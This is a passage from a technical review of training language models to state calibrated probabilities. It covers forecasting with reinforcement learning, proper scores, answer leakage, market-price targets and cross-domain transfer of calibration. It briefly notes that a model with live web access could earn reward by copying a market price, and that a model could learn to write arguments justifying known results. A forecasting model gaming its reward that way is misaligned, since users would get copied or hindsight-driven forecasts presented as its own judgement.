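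They also trained the model on several forecasts of the same event, made on different dates and each scored against the eventual outcome. This lowered the Brier score to 0.626, from 0.668 when the model forecast each event on one date only. The benefit was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. The extra forecasts let the model learn how much weight to give the available evidence at different times before the event, even though they add no new outcomes.

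None of these forecasters was as accurate as the markets. Polymarket's prices had a Brier score of 0.151 on the questions used by Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, so training closed a bit more than a third of the gap between the model and the market. But the trained models' forecasts seem to have contained some information that the prices did not reflect. In a simulation with one small bet on every question, the two best models would have returned more than 10%. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues examined one of them more closely and found that nearly all its profit came from questions that the market put between 40% and 60%. The untrained model would also have made a profit, though a smaller one, and real bets might have moved the prices.

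### Does the choice of proper score matter?

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues compared five proper scores. Four gave Brier scores between 0.165 and 0.168 and ECEs between 0.043 and 0.057. The fifth, Beta(8,8), did clearly worse, with a Brier score of 0.173 and an ECE of 0.095, not much below the untrained model's ECE of 0.110.

The Beta(8,8) score gives nearly all its weight to errors in forecasts near 50%. It penalizes a small error near 10% less than a thousandth as much as the same error near 50%. Fewer than three in ten of the events happened, so many of the right forecasts must have been low, where training on this score does almost nothing to correct errors. This is probably why the model trained on it was so poorly calibrated, although that model also wrote much longer answers than the others, so it may have differed in other ways.

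The difference between the Brier and log rewards is too small to support a firm conclusion. The log reward gave the lower ECE and the Brier reward the higher AUROC, but the main comparison trained only one model per reward. When these two conditions were repeated three times, the small differences in overall performance varied from run to run. A statistical estimate of where the improvement came from was consistent across runs. It indicated that the log reward made forecasts less erratic, while the Brier reward helped the model use more of the relevant information.

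### Keeping the answers out

A model that trains on past events can learn the answers instead of learning to forecast, for example if it read about the events during pretraining. *Future-as-Label* therefore used only training events that were settled after the model's knowledge cutoff. Ye, Zhang and colleagues used events that came after the release of the model they trained.

News articles can also give the answer away if a search engine misdates them. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues retrieved only headlines dated before the forecast. They then had another model, OpenAI's o3, look for articles that revealed too much, and dropped the affected questions from the test.

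Choosing only settled questions can also leak answers, though less obviously. Take the question "Will the minister resign before the end of the year?" If it is already settled when a researcher builds the dataset in June, the minister has almost certainly resigned, because a "no" would not be final until the end of December. A model could learn that questions with distant deadlines usually end in "yes". Turtel, Franklin and colleagues avoided this in their test by keeping only questions whose original closing date had passed.

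Training data can also contain answers to test questions. In the same experiment, every test forecast was dated after the last training question was settled. *Future-as-Label* separated training from testing a little less strictly. Its training forecasts ended on January 30, 2025 and its test forecasts began on February 1, but some of the events were weeks away when the model forecast them, so a few training outcomes could have come from the test period.

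*Future-as-Label* used a separate language model to determine the outcomes of its generated questions from later news, and discarded the questions that model could not settle with confidence. Errors in these labels don't average out, although the paper treats them as noise. If the labels are wrong 5% of the time in both directions, an event with a true chance of 2% will be labelled "yes" about 7% of the time, and a model trained on those labels should learn to predict about 7%. A test with labels from the same source would not reveal the error. The Metaculus questions are a useful check because their labels come from a different source, and the trained model improved on them as well.

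The surest protection against leaked answers is to ask about events that are still undecided, because their answers don't exist yet. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes a training environment in which the model searches for evidence on such questions and is rewarded once the outcome is known. Training has to wait for these outcomes, which favours questions that are settled within days. A model that can search the live web may also find a market price for the event. It could then earn a good reward by copying that price, so it would partly be learning to repeat a stated probability instead of learning from outcomes.

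### Drift towards 0% and 100%

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues found that some of their models' forecasts drifted towards 0% and 100% when they trained on the larger dataset and kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation. One model trained with standard GRPO made 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Many of these extreme forecasts from standard GRPO were exactly 0% or 100%. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model wrote that the chance was "almost zero" and then answered 0.000.

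Some events are nearly certain, so extreme forecasts can be correct, and a 7.9% share might even be too low. But a forecast of exactly zero is hard to defend for something that could easily happen. The Brier score does little to discourage it. If the true chance is 2%, the expected penalty for a forecast of 0% is only 0.0004 higher than for a forecast of 2%. The log score penalizes a forecast of zero much more heavily.

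Longer training seems mainly to give the false target more time to move, rather than causing the drift by itself. In *Future-as-Label*, which left out the division by the standard deviation, the Brier score and ECE were still improving when training ended. In the gene experiments, the three algorithms without this division reached their best validation reward in the fifteenth of 16 passes through the data, while standard GRPO's reward began to fall early.

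Training on the same questions repeatedly also risks overfitting. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues found severe overfitting when the model went back to questions whose outcomes it had already seen, so they showed it each question only once, in order of date. Bereket and Leskovec made 16 passes through their training data and still got good calibration on new genes. It is not clear why the results differ, but news events may be easier to memorise, since a question about a named politician and a date is more distinctive than one about a gene and a list of 15 others.

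In the forecasting experiments, removing the division without further safeguards sometimes made the model switch between English and Chinese in the middle of an answer or write fragments of nonsense. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues added penalties for gibberish, unexpected changes of language and forecasts without an explanation. With these penalties and the larger dataset, such faults became rarer but did not disappear, and 13.1% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%.

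## Training on stated probabilities, and direct comparisons with outcomes

To train a model on a probability such as "70%" instead of an outcome such as "it rained", a developer needs a source for the probability. If the question is whether the model's own answer is right, the developer can have it answer many times and use the fraction that are correct. For events in the world, historical records may show how often similar cases ended a certain way. The developer could also use market prices or another model's estimates.

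Success rates and historical frequencies are averages of outcomes. If a model gets a question right in 35 of 50 attempts, the developer can train it on 50 labels of 1 or 0, or on the single figure of 70%. The single figure adds no information to the 50 labels, so if it works better, the reason must be that it is less noisy or suits the training method. Market prices can add traders' knowledge, along with their errors.

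### Success rates as targets

This kind of training goes back to *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), in which Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) to state its confidence in its own answers to arithmetic questions. They divided the training questions into about a hundred sub-tasks by operation, number of digits and number format, and measured GPT-3's accuracy on each. If GPT-3 solved 61% of the questions in a sub-task, the training text gave "61%" as the confidence for every answer in that sub-task, including the wrong ones. The answers stayed fixed, so only the stated confidence could improve.

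These targets are crude. Lin and colleagues point out that the target for "10 × 10 = 100" might be low because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. A model that learned the targets perfectly would state lower probabilities for the kinds of question it gets wrong more often, but those probabilities would not separate right answers from wrong ones among questions of the same kind.

Lin and colleagues also trained a version of the model on outcomes. Its training data contained the same questions and answers, each followed by "True" or "False", and its confidence was the probability it assigned to the token "True". They trained both versions on addition and subtraction, then tested them on multiplication and division and on questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208.

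| Source of confidence | Several right answers: Brier score | Calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on success rates, verbalized | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Trained on outcomes, probability of "True" | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Untrained, token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Same confidence every time | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

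(The calibration error is an ECE whose bins all contain the same number of answers.)

Training on success rates worked better for questions with several right answers, while training on outcomes worked better for multiplication and division. On those problems, the model trained on success rates did no better than a constant forecast, and the untrained token probabilities had the best Brier score.

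GPT-3 did much better on the questions with several right answers than on the training questions, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21%. The version trained on outcomes was very underconfident on them. Lin and colleagues think it probably overfitted. They could stop training on success rates when the Brier score stopped improving, but had no such check for the version trained on outcomes. The two versions differed in their labels, in how they expressed confidence and in how well the experimenters could control overfitting, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the labels alone.

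GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated with 50 examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning as it was after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. It probably already contained rough information about which questions it would get wrong and mainly had to learn how to express it. The fine-tuned model also seemed to write only percentages that had appeared in its training targets.

Lin and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning as less principled than reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule. They say they chose it partly because it was easier to run on OpenAI's service. More recent work uses both methods, one after the other.

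### Success rates before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can't easily teach a model to write "30%" if the model almost never writes it. Wang, Luo and colleagues, who identified this problem, propose a round of SFT beforehand, which they call CalibSFT. The model first answers each training question 50 times. Each response then gets a confidence target that is half the success rate on that question and half the response's own result:

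target = ½ × success rate + ½ × (1 if right, 0 if wrong)

If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the success rate is 60%. The right responses get a target of 80% and the wrong ones get 30%. These targets still average 60%, but unlike Lin and colleagues' targets, they differ between right and wrong answers to the same question.

The model solved many questions either every time or never, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. To keep these extremes from dominating, Wang, Luo and colleagues drew the same number of responses for each target value. This trains the model to write the whole range of numbers. The average target no longer matches the model's real success rate, but in their tests this made little difference to calibration.

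Training uses the confidence tokens from every response, but the reasoning and answer tokens only from correct ones. A wrong response can therefore teach the model to state low confidence without teaching it to repeat the mistake. The two parts of the training have equal weight.

The table gives averages over eight mathematics tests for Qwen3-8B. RLCR is the reward that adds a Brier penalty to correctness.

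| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.72 | 0.332 | 0.344 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.80 | 0.173 | 0.142 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.144 | 0.145 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.128 | 0.086 |

Comparing CalibSFT alone with RLCR alone comes close to comparing training on stated probabilities with training on outcomes, since both used the same model and the same collection of mathematics problems. Their ECE was practically the same. RLCR ranked answers slightly better and made the model more accurate, which CalibSFT did not. But using both was clearly better than using either alone. Wang, Luo and colleagues repeated the test with four other confidence rewards. Starting from CalibSFT lowered the ECE and raised the AUROC every time, although the ECE fell by less than 0.03 with three of them.

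CalibSFT needs reinforcement learning afterwards, perhaps partly because SFT does not average its targets. Wang, Luo and colleagues prove that their mixed targets have the right optimum under any strictly proper score, but SFT scores the text of the percentage, not its value. If the model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones on the question with a 60% success rate, it will learn to write "80%" in 60% of cases and "30%" in the other 40%, although the best number is 60% every time. RLCR can correct this because it scores the value of the number.

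### True numbers against coin flips

Levy ran a more controlled comparison in an Oxford thesis from 2025, to which the author added a note in October 2026. It used school mathematics problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75, and treated each answer as a percentage. If the answer is 60, for example, the hidden probability is 60%. Levy then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO in three ways:

- With the **true number**, the model lost reward according to the squared distance between its answer and 60.
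- With a **coin flip**, it lost reward according to the squared distance from either 100 or 0, where 100 came up with a probability of 60%.
- With a **format-only** reward, it earned reward just for laying out its answer as instructed.

Levy found that the model gave the exact answer to the original problem about 75% of the time after training on the true numbers and 67.5% of the time with the format-only reward. The coin flips gave inconsistent results, with one early run close to the true-number model and another close to the format-only model. Levy therefore repeated this condition with different flips and found an average of about 65% after 512 problems, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points between runs.

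The true numbers were clearly better, by about four of these standard deviations. Levy also concludes that the coin flips were usually harmful, because they did worse than the format-only reward, which gave no information. This conclusion is less certain, since the difference is only one standard deviation.

The model unsurprisingly learned little from 512 flips. If the right answer is 60 and the model answers 60 in one attempt and 70 in another, 60 always scores better against the true number, but 70 scores better against a coin flip whenever the flip gives 100. It would take about 380 flips for the average advantage of 60 to reach twice its standard error. Each problem had only one flip, which was used to score all 16 of the model's attempts, so extra attempts did not average out the luck.

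Levy concludes that true probabilities allow training that is "orders of magnitude faster". The experiment did not measure how many flips would match the true numbers, but this calculation makes the claim plausible for small errors. The advantage shrinks for larger errors. For example, an answer of 90 would need only about 43 flips.

The algorithm also disadvantaged the coin flips. Levy kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which favours overconfident forecasts of chance events but is mostly harmless when the target is fixed. In the 2026 note, Levy regrets this and says it weakens the thesis's results on outcomes. A fair repeat would leave out the division in both conditions and use many more problems.

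The measure was also strict, since an answer of 59 counted as wrong if the right answer was 60, even though a forecast of 59% would be almost as good. The experiment therefore tests whether a reward helps a model find an exact number, which is more than calibration requires. It also assumes a teacher that can state the true probability, which no one can do for a real election result.

### Good guesses against correct answers

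Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also used an ideal teacher, but one that makes choices instead of stating numbers. In their task, a language model recommends flights to a simulated customer over five rounds. In each round, it picks one of three flights and is then told which one the customer prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model has to infer from the customer's choices how much each of these matters to the customer.

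With only 624 possible customers, a simple program can calculate exactly how likely each one is after every choice. Qiu and colleagues call this program the Bayesian Assistant. It chooses the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. The language models they later fine-tuned were hardly better than guessing before training, choosing correctly less than 40% of the time even after five rounds.

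Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on example conversations. In one version of the examples, the assistant always recommended the flight the customer wanted. In the other, it made the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which are often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows how often each model was right after five rounds.

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
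|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Imitating the Bayesian guesses worked much better than imitating the correct answers. In the first round the assistant knows nothing about the customer, so a correct recommendation is luck, and the model can't learn from the conversation how to repeat it. The Bayesian guess depends only on what the customer has revealed so far.

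Noise may not be the whole explanation, because Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they tried larger training sets. With enough examples, the flight most likely to suit the customer should also be the most common correct answer, so both kinds of training should lead to the same choices. A model may learn to update on evidence more easily from a teacher that visibly does so than from correct answers, which show an assistant that knows the customer's taste from the start.

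This is only indirect evidence about calibration, because the training texts contained no probabilities and the main measure was accuracy. Qiu and colleagues also asked the models to rate the customer's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5, and used the models' token probabilities for these numbers to infer which flight the customer would prefer. For Gemma, the inferred flight was right 72% of the time after training on Bayesian guesses and 64% after training on correct answers, and the result for Llama was similar. For Qwen it was 36% in both cases, about the same as before training, even though Qwen had learned to choose better flights.

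Models trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses kept their advantage when they recommended hotels and shop products, which were not in the training data. They also did better than the Bayesian Assistant itself when the customers were 500 real people, apparently because it assumes perfectly consistent customers, and people's choices did not always match the preferences they had stated.

### Market prices against outcomes

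For real events, Levy used market prices in place of the unknown true probabilities. Levy trained the model on the 512 most-traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket. The model read a short summary of relevant news, written by another model with web access, and gave a probability. Its reward was the log score it would earn on average if the market price were the true probability. Levy capped the penalty on any one question at 5.

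On this measure, answering 50% every time scores −0.69 whatever the prices are. Each Qwen model was trained twice, and the table shows the average scores:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | not trained |

The untrained Qwen models were worse than a constant 50%, and after one pass through the questions all three were better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model from 2024. Larger models did not end up better than smaller ones. (The best and the worst single run both came from the 7-billion-parameter model.)

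Levy suggests that the news summaries limited how well any model could do. In one case, the summary wrongly implied that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had counted as broken, and the model answered 100% when the market price was below 1%. With longer summaries, Claude improved more than the trained models did.

The trained models may also have all stopped at about the same level partly because they had little left to gain. Even a perfect copy of the market prices would score below zero. At a price of 10%, for example, the best possible score is −0.33. A constant forecast can also do quite well if most prices are low. If the prices averaged 15%, answering 15% every time would score −0.42, as good as two of the trained models. The comparison doesn't include such a forecast, so it is hard to tell how much the models learned about individual questions.

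Scoring against prices also favours models trained on prices. If traders were wrong about something, a model that copied their error would get a better score than one that avoided it. Claude had no training on this task, so it is a weak baseline. The results show that a small model can quickly learn to agree with a market, but not that its probabilities match how often the events happen.

Levy found that four of the 512 summaries in the main experiment revealed the exact price or one close to it. Even if all four were among the last 128 questions, which were the test set, they could change the gap between two models by at most 0.16. The trained models led Claude by 0.2 to 0.3, and Claude was given the same summaries, so the revealed prices do not explain that lead.

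Levy also trained models on outcomes alone, using settled questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus. The models could look up Wikipedia articles as they stood before the forecast, rather than reading news summaries. These models, with up to 14 billion parameters, ended up answering 50% to every question, for a Brier score of 0.25. Levy thinks the outcomes were probably too noisy for efficient training at this scale.

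A model could get stuck at 50%. Suppose it knows nothing useful about a question and answers 10%, 50% and 90% in three attempts. If the event happens, the Brier penalties are 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, and if it doesn't, they are the same in reverse order. The 50% answer's penalty is below the average of 0.36 in both cases, so training reinforces that answer every time. Once every attempt gives 50%, they all earn the same reward and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* similarly warns that rewards based only on outcomes can, in some set-ups, encourage a model to give the same general rate for everything.

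GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a less obvious cause, because it normally pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%. Poor information could be as much a cause as noisy outcomes. A model that found useful evidence on Wikipedia would usually have beaten a forecast of 50%.

The price-trained and outcome-trained models therefore can't be compared directly. They answered different questions with different information, and Levy scored one group against prices and the other against results. Levy also suggests that noise in the outcomes explains why other attempts to train on them gave weaker results, citing an early version of the work by Turtel, Franklin and colleagues. But their 14-billion-parameter model matched or beat OpenAI's much stronger o1 in accuracy, and *Future-as-Label* also improved a model's calibration using outcomes alone. Training on outcomes can clearly work for real events,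 so Levy's failed run shows only that it did not work in that set-up.

### Win rates in American football

American football produces enough data to replace single outcomes with frequencies. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state the chance, at any point in a game, that the team with the ball would win. Training failed when they scored each forecast against the game's result. They identify two separate faults, one in the label and one in the model's reasoning.

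The label is noisy, and one result sets the labels for every play in a game, so a thousand plays from ten games contain only ten independent results. Singh and colleagues replaced the result with an empirical win rate, the share of teams in similar situations that won in past games. If 70% of them won, the model gets the highest reward for saying 70%, regardless of that game's result.

The fault in the reasoning comes from how reinforcement learning assigns credit. The model wrote an argument before its forecast, and the usual update reinforces the whole response, so a forecast that earns a high reward also reinforces the argument, even if it was bad. Over time, the model's arguments became incoherent. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes a related danger, in which a model learns to write arguments that explain the known result instead of weighing the evidence available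 beforehand.

Singh and colleagues protected the reasoning in two ways. One version of the model gave its forecast without reasoning. The other reasoned, but a gradient mask excluded the reasoning from the update, so training changed only how the model wrote the final number. With the mask, the model's forecasts still followed from its arguments.

Win rates reduce the noise in the reward, but the update can still rewrite the reasoning. The mask prevents that without making single game results any less noisy. The successful models had both changes, so their success doesn't show that single outcomes would fail if the reasoning were protected. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues and *Future-as-Label* succeeded with single outcomes and no such mask, perhaps partly because their questions were about many separate events rather than many moments in the same games.

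The version without reasoning became as well calibrated as the betting market, and better calibrated than a frontier model without special training. But its Brier score was no better than the frontier model's, so the frontier model must have been better at separating likely wins from unlikely ones. A simple statistical table of game situations reached the same Brier score. The training targets came from the same kind of record as the table, so this result fits the theory that a student trained on a teacher's numbers will struggle to do better than the teacher.

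The market kept a small advantage, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information that the model and the table did not have. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that win rates still contain some noise when they are estimated from a limited number of similar situations. Using larger groups of situations reduces this noise but can introduce bias. If a group contains both strong and weak teams that lead by three points, its win rate will be too low for the strong teams and too high for the weak ones.

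The win rates are averages of outcomes, so this experiment shows that averaging outcomes before training can be better than leaving the model to average them, at least when the averages are easy to calculate. It doesn't show that an outside source of probabilities is better than outcomes. Most political questions have no large record of nearly identical situations from which to calculate such averages.

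### Blending prices with outcomes

For company mergers, a market gives a probability long before the outcome is known. Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict whether announced mergers would succeed, using both the market's probability and the eventual outcome in the same training target.

They calculated the market's probability from share prices. Suppose a buyer offers $50 a share for a company whose shares cost $40 before the announcement. If the shares now trade at $48, they have covered 80% of the distance from $40 to $50, which implies about an 80% chance that the deal goes through. (The full calculation also adjusts for interest and for movements in the wider market, and counts a higher bid from someone else as a success.)

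The target for the probability of failure is then

target = α × (market's probability of failure) + (1 − α) × (1 if the deal failed, 0 if not)

The weight α starts at 0.3 when the companies announce the deal and falls gradually to zero. The market therefore matters most at the beginning, when the result is hardest to predict. Jajal and colleagues take the price from seven days after the forecast date, to give traders time to absorb the news.

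If the market price implies a 20% chance of failure, the first target is 6% for a deal that later succeeds and 76% for one that later fails. These targets average 20% if the price is right, and if it is wrong, their average is off by only 30% as much as the price. For deals with the same price, the targets have about half the variance of the outcomes (0.7² = 0.49). Even a fairly small weight on the price therefore removes a lot of noise and adds little bias.

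Jajal and colleagues tested the model on 404 deals announced after those in the training data. Removing the market price from the targets raised the Brier score from 0.151 to 0.181. Worse calibration accounted for the whole increase, with calibration error rising from 0.039 to 0.081. The model separated good deals from bad ones slightly better without the price.

This is good evidence that prices helped, but the calibration error does not measure how well the forecasts match real frequencies. Jajal and colleagues gave successful and failed deals equal total weight because failures are rare and costly for investors. About 84% of the deals in the dataset were completed, so a deal with a real 84% chance of success is scored as if it had a 50% chance.

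The training method may also have made the outcomes look less useful than they are. Without the price, SFT taught the model to write 0% or 100% as the probability of failure. Applying a proper scoring rule to the written number could have made better use of the same outcomes. Blending makes the targets less extreme but does not remove the problem. A model that could not tell which of the deals in the example would fail would usually write 6%, not 20%.

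The model trained on blended targets also beat the market, with a Brier score of 0.151 against 0.199 for market probabilities that Jajal and colleagues had recalibrated on past deals. GPT-4o scored 0.201 before fine-tuning. Without prices in its targets, the model scored 0.181, which was still better than the market. Two other changes to the training had similar effects. Another model had written a sample analysis of each past deal, using the known result to choose which of the facts available at the time to emphasise. Removing that hindsight raised the Brier score to 0.183, and training on half as many deals raised it to 0.177. Jajal and colleagues did not report a version trained on prices alone, so their experiment doesn't show how much outcomes add to prices.

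## Whether calibration learned in one domain holds in another

A developer can't collect outcomes for every kind of question users will ask, so a calibrated model is useful only if its calibration carries over to other kinds. The people Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained carried their calibration over to some tasks but not others. For language models, whether calibration carries over depends a lot on what changes between training and testing.

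The smallest change between training and testing is a new dataset in the same subject, such as competition problems after training on other mathematics. A larger one is a new subject, such as trivia after mathematics. The format can also change, for example from yes-or-no questions to questions that ask for a name. The model can change too, if a developer fits a confidence estimator to one version and uses it on another. Many tests combine these changes. For example, going from mathematics problems with numerical answers to multiple-choice science questions changes both the subject and the format.

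### How a constant confidence can look calibrated

Suppose a model always states 60% confidence. Its ECE is zero on a dataset where it gets 60% of the answers right and 0.30 on one where it gets 90% right, although it behaves the same way on both. A low ECE in a new domain may therefore mean only that the new questions are about as hard as the old ones.

One easy way to check for this is to calculate the ECE of an imaginary model that always states its accuracy in the training domain. Another is to look at AUROC, which is 0.5 for any constant confidence.

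*CALIBER* reports on a 30-billion-parameter model whose low calibration error on mathematics, its own domain, did not carry over to other domains. The model stated its confidence before it started to reason. On mathematics, its ECE was 0.023, the second lowest of the seven models of that size, but its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance. Its ECE rose to 0.190 on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), where it was right 61% of the time, 0.183 on trivia (TriviaQA), where it was right 62% of the time, and 0.756 on obscure facts (SimpleQA), where it was right 5% of the time. A model that stated about 80% every time would get the same four ECEs.

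### RLCR on six other datasets

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with RLCR, which adds a Brier penalty to the reward for correctness. They tested it on six datasets it had not trained on. Its average ECE on these was 0.21, much worse than its 0.03 on HotpotQA but better than the base model's 0.40 and the RLVR model's 0.46. Its average AUROC was 0.68, almost the same as its 0.69 on HotpotQA.

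The next table compares RLCR on each dataset with a hypothetical model that has the same accuracy but always states 62% confidence, RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA.

| Test | Accuracy | RLCR: ECE | Always 62%: ECE | RLCR: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPQA | 42% | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
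| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| **Average** | 56% | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.68 |

On average, RLCR's ECE was only slightly better than the constant's, and nearly all of that advantage came from SimpleQA. On the other five datasets, both averaged 0.18. RLCR's confidence moved in the right direction, but much too little. The figures imply that it averaged about 46% on SimpleQA, where accuracy was 12%, and 61% on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy was 91%.

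RLCR's ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones is the better result. A model that always stated the same probability would have an AUROC of 0.5 on every dataset, as the RLVR model did. RLCR's better Brier score (0.21, against 0.25 for the constant probability) reflects this ability to rank.

ECE can mislead because a model can score well while stating nearly the same confidence for every answer. On CommonsenseQA, the RLVR model stated nearly 100% confidence after almost every answer and happened to be right 91% of the time. Its ECE was therefore only 0.09, compared with 0.30 for RLCR. Damani and colleagues call this match between confidence and accuracy a spurious correlation.

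Two other models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, were also trained with RLCR on HotpotQA. Qwen3-8B had a lower ECE on the six other datasets than on HotpotQA (0.17 against 0.23) and a higher AUROC (0.71 against 0.58). OLMo-2-7B had a higher ECE on the other datasets (0.20 against 0.09), but its AUROC was also higher (0.65 against 0.58). Right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart in some datasets than in others, so a higher AUROC in a new domain doesn't mean that the model is better at judging its own answers there.

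Calibration learned on mathematics transferred less well. RLCR's ECE rose from 0.10 on mathematics to 0.25 on five datasets from other subjects, and its AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.60. The AUROC of a classifier trained on the RLVR model's right and wrong answers fell much further, from 0.78 to 0.55.

Adding a short round of SFT before RLCR gave the best calibration outside mathematics, with an ECE of 0.18, but accuracy there was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the SFT. Damani and colleagues read the model's answers and found that it often reasoned its way to the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Training on mathematics had taught it that answers are numbers. After a warning about this mistake was added to the prompt, accuracy rose to 49.8%, but the ECE also rose, to 0.21.

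### Three possible reasons for RLCR's transfer

Damani and colleagues offer three explanations of why RLCR carries over better than a separate classifier:

- The model writes out its reasons for doubt before it states a confidence.
- Its accuracy improves during training, so its confidence has to keep adapting, which may make what it learns more robust.
- The same network answers and judges, so the judgement can use whatever the network represents while it solves the problem.

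"Beyond Binary Rewards" directly tests only the first explanation, that the written analysis improves calibration. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its average expected calibration error (ECE) on the six datasets from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking the RLVR model to write one lowered its ECE from 0.46 to 0.39. The analysis therefore helps, but the reward matters more, since the RLCR model without the analysis still had a lower ECE than the RLVR model with it.

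Another of their experiments bears on the second explanation. They gave the Brier reward to a finished RLVR model whose answers were no longer improving. On the six datasets, this model had an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.57, both worse than RLCR's. But it was poor at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones even on HotpotQA, so it had learned little about ranking that could carry over to the six datasets.

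The evidence on the third explanation is mixed. The classifier, a separate network, had an ECE of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.58 on the six datasets, which is consistent with that explanation. However, a linear probe that read the RLVR model's internal state did even worse, with an ECE of 0.38 and an AUROC of 0.53. Access to the solver's internal state is evidently not enough, at least for such a simple probe.

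### A second network that learns during training

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) test the second explanation more closely in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, although they designed the experiment for another purpose. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and recorded the model's internal state for each response and whether the answer was right. A small separate network called CoCal then learned to predict correctness from these records, in the order they arose. Another network, PostCal, had the same design and used the same questions, with as many responses per question, but learned only from the finished model's responses.

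The table gives averages over five mathematics tests and five sets of factual questions. The last row again shows an imaginary model that always states the GRPO model's accuracy on mathematics.

| Source of confidence | Mathematics: ECE | AUROC | Factual questions: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCal | 0.103 | 0.884 | 0.104 | 0.725 |
| PostCal | 0.120 | 0.876 | 0.176 | 0.651 |
| RLCR, verbalized | 0.105 | 0.857 | 0.354 | 0.666 |
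| DCPO, verbalized | 0.139 | 0.831 | 0.483 | 0.624 |
| Sampling agreement (ten answers) | 0.129 | 0.904 | 0.322 | 0.739 |
| Token probability | 0.172 | 0.843 | 0.559 | 0.717 |
| Always 64% | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

CoCal was only slightly better than PostCal on mathematics but clearly better on factual questions. This supports the idea that a confidence estimate becomes more robust if it learns from a model at many stages, but doesn't prove it. CoCal's records also contained more wrong answers, which may have made it more cautious, and the two networks differed in training order and settings.

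CoCal's average level of confidence carried over well from mathematics to factual questions. Its ECE hardly changed even though accuracy fell from 64% to 31%, whereas the constant-confidence baseline's ECE rose to 0.33. CoCal's ranking of answers by confidence carried over less well. Its AUROC fell to 0.725, no better than that of sampling agreement, which requires no confidence training but needs ten answers to each question. On factual questions, the training therefore mostly corrected the average level of confidence.

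RLCR failed the constant-confidence check in this experiment. The model's accuracy fell from 54% on mathematics to 31% on factual questions, but its average confidence rose slightly, from 60% to 62%. Always stating 54% would have given an ECE of about 0.24, lower than the model's actual 0.354. Ni and colleagues' version of RLCR may have been weak, because it kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Damani and colleagues left out. On one competition test, this version gave more than 99% of its answers a confidence in the lowest or highest tenth of the range.

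CoCal's estimate comes from a separate network, so the percentage the model itself writes is no better than before. Using the estimate also requires access to the model's internal state.

### When the model changes

Ni and colleagues also trained CoCal on records up to one stage of the model's GRPO training and tested it on the model from a stage not covered by those records. The ECE stayed between 0.092 and 0.119 and the AUROC between 0.869 and 0.893, so a developer may not need a new estimator after every round of further training.

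CoCal also worked on models trained differently. Its estimates were better than the models' own written confidence at all three stages tested for DCPO and early in training for RLCR, but less consistently so later in RLCR training. Ni and colleagues think this is because RLCR changes how the model writes its responses, which also changes the internal states that CoCal uses.

All of these models were versions of Qwen3-8B. For the larger Qwen3-14B, whose internal states have a different size, Ni and colleagues trained a new network. Their results therefore don't show that a learned confidence estimate can transfer between model families.

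### From mathematics to science, trivia and obscure facts

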